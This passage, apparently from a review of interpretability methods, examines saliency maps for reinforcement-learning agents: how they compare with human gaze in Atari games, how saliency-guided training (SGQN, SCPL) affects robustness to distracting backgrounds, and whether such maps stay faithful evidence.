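Maps helped viewers spot the agent that relied on hint pixels and helped chess players solve puzzles. But a map can be helpful without being faithful, and these studies can't show whether viewers would notice an unfaithful one. A study could test this by showing some participants maps of a different agent or an untrained network. If they trusted the agent as much as participants who saw its real maps did, their trust would come from seeing a map, regardless of what it marked.

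### Comparing maps with human gaze

Eye movements are easier to measure than a viewer's expectations. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, compared agents' saliency maps with where expert players looked in six Atari games. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* counts this study as one of only two earlier ones to analyse agents' maps systematically and quantitatively.

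Agents and people reach different situations, so Guo and colleagues trained a network to predict where a person would look in any frame. On new frames from human play, its predictions correlated with real gaze at 0.562. They then made local blur maps of PPO agents for 100 frames per game and compared the maps with the predicted gaze.

The average correlation was 0.170 before training and 0.320 after. More than half of the final correlation was therefore present before training, probably because people and untrained networks both respond to visible objects. Maps of agents trained from different random starting points had an average correlation of 0.924 with each other, though shared blank areas may account for some of that agreement.

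As training went on, the agents' saliency maps became more similar to human gaze and their game scores rose. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.813 across the games, compared with 0.404 when Guo and colleagues replaced human gaze with a map of movement on the screen. For agents trained with other algorithms, the correlation averaged 0.631 in five games. Similarity to human gaze may therefore be a useful sign of how far training has progressed. But two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither affects the other.

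Similarity to human gaze was also a poor guide to individual decisions. In Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps were more like human gaze just before the agent lost a life than in ordinary play. In one frame, the map marked both Pac-Man and a ghost, much as the gaze model did, and the agent ran into the ghost. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, the maps became less like human gaze before the agent lost a life.

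Guo and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's saliency map with human gaze to diagnose its failures. If the two match, the agent has identified the right objects but chosen the wrong action. If they don't, it has failed to attend to what matters. This works only if the map faithfully shows what the agent relies on. In one Breakout frame, the ball was dark on the map, and they concluded that neglecting the ball had probably contributed to the agent's failure. But the Pong agent of Greydanus and colleagues won nearly all its games even though the approaching ball stayed dark on its maps.

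Gaze is also an incomplete record of what people use. Players rarely look directly at their own character, although they need to know where it is, and they can remember an object without looking at it again. Guo and colleagues therefore added a second measure, intended to penalise an agent only for missing what people looked at:

D = sum over pixels of Q × ln(Q / P)

Here Q is the human map and P is the agent's map, scaled to add up to 1. Because of this scaling, the measure D also penalises the agent's map for highlighting places the person did not look at. If a person looks only at the ball and the agent's map marks only the ball, D is 0. If the map divides its score equally between the ball and the agent's paddle, D rises to ln 2, or 0.69, even though the map still marks the ball.

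Even a perfect record of human attention would not solve the basic problem, because a saliency method that did not use the agent at all and returned the predicted gaze would match human gaze perfectly under either measure. Guo and colleagues call for experiments that change the game state, and they recommend using their comparison to find unusual frames that may suggest hypotheses. This is a sensible use, because an odd map is worth investigating whether the fault lies in the map or in the policy.

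### Training agents with their own maps

Some researchers have built the expectation of a sensible map into training itself. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, wanted agents that would ignore distracting backgrounds. Their method, SGQN, adds two objectives to an existing algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC). The first uses guided backpropagation to find the highest-scoring pixels for a Q-value, blacks out the rest, and penalises any change in the estimate:

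loss = [Q(s, a) − Q(s × M, a)]²

M is 1 for the pixels the map keeps and 0 for the others. The second objective trains the network to predict M from an altered copy of the image, such as one blended with an unrelated photograph.

Bertoin and colleagues trained agents on five simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, always with the same background. They then tested the agents with videos in the background. In the harder version of the test, the videos also replaced the ground and the shadows. These are the average returns:

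| Training | Original background | Easier videos | Harder videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| With the masking objective | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| With the prediction objective | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| With both (SGQN) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

With the harder videos, SGQN's return was 60% higher than that of the next best method, SVEA, which trains on altered images without using saliency.

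*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea with a method called SCPL. SCPL also applies the masking objective to altered images, trains the network to predict rewards and the next situation, and penalises the policy for acting differently when only the background has changed. Its average score on the harder videos was 853. In a driving simulator with five kinds of unfamiliar weather, it drove 69% farther without a collision than the best earlier method tested.

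### Do cleaner maps explain the gains?

Bertoin, Sun and their colleagues measured the improvements in return by running the agents, so those results hold whatever caused them. The explanation that the agents did better because they attended to the right pixels needs separate evidence.

Bertoin and colleagues show example maps from the harder videos. SGQN's map lies precisely on the moving figure, while the other agents' maps include some background. Sun and colleagues measured how well maps matched masks of the task-relevant pixels, and report accuracy, AUC and F1 averaged over the five tasks. Accuracy is the share of all pixels that the map classifies correctly, so it is not very informative when the relevant area is small. If the moving figure filled 7% of the frame, a map that marked no pixels would have an accuracy of 0.93, about the same as SGQN's reported 0.932. F1 is more informative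 because it combines the share of marked pixels that are relevant with the share of relevant pixels that are marked.

| Method | AUC | F1 | Return, harder videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 0.833 | 0.462 | 467 |
| SGQN | 0.862 | 0.463 | 747 |
| SCPL | 0.908 | 0.566 | 853 |

SGQN's return was 280 points higher than SVEA's, though their F1 scores were practically the same. Ranking the three methods by AUC gives the same order as ranking them by return, but this would happen by chance one time in six. The averages also suggest that the example frames of Bertoin and colleagues gave too favourable an impression of SGQN's maps.

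All three scores measure how well a map matches what people expect, as does the overlap between attention and objects in robot policies. That expectation is partly justified here, because an unrelated video can't help an agent control a walking figure. But if the video distracts the policy anyway, a faithful map would highlight the video and get a lower F1.

The masking objective can also improve an agent even if the map is not faithful. It trains the network to give the same estimate when most of the image is black, so the network depends less on whatever the mask hides. A mediocre map might work nearly as well if it usually kept the moving figure visible. Training another group of agents with masks from a simple motion detector would test this.

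The experiments that remove parts of each method don't settle the question either. SGQN with only its prediction objective scored 375 on the harder videos, while SODA, a similar method whose training targets don't use saliency, scored 430. In SCPL, adding the masking objective and training on altered images raised SAC's return from 145 to 733. SVEA also trains on altered images and reached 467, so masking may account for the remaining 266 points, although the two methods may differ in other ways.

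*Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also attributes weak performance on images partly to attention to irrelevant regions, in this case for agents that learn general skills before they are given a task. With a saliency-guided image encoder, the agents' value estimates matched their actual returns more closely. But the encoder also learned to predict the next observation and the action taken, which could have helped without any saliency map.

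### Is the map still a useful check after such training?

A tidy saliency map is weaker evidence about a policy if the agent was trained to satisfy an objective based on that map. Suppose a walking figure and its shadow always have the same horizontal position during training. On a normal frame, the network could estimate that position as 0.6 × figure + 0.4 × shadow. On a masked frame, which it can recognise by the large black area, it could use the figure alone. Both calculations give the same answer, so the network fully satisfies the masking objective. If the mask keeps only the highest-scoring pixels, it will show the figure and leave out the shadow, even though removing the shadow from a normal frame would change the estimate.

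SGQN's average return fell from 906 on the easier videos to 747 on the harder ones, which replace the ground and shadows. The agent may still depend partly on the ground and shadows, or the harder videos may simply be more distracting. Bertoin and colleagues describe their agents as interpretable by design because the network predicts its own map. That prediction cannot be more faithful than the guided backpropagation maps it learned from, and the network could predict those maps well by learning to outline the figure in every frame. Bertoin and colleagues also acknowledge that such maps rest on an anthropomorphic idea of what a visual policy should be.

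Some evidence points the other way. Bertoin and colleagues cite work in which saliency-guided training improved the gradient maps of classifiers. Training on masked images also brings the black patches used in a later occlusion map closer to the training distribution. But an insertion or deletion test that uses the same maps and black fill would largely repeat the training objective.

Neither the SGQN nor the SCPL experiments use a planted cue to test whether the map still reveals a shortcut after saliency-guided training. One could add a coloured strip that indicates the figure's position and train agents with and without saliency guidance. Changing only the strip would show how much each agent depended on it. If the maps of guided agents that depended on the strip marked it less than the maps of equally dependent unguided agents, the guidance would have made the maps less useful for detecting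 shortcuts.
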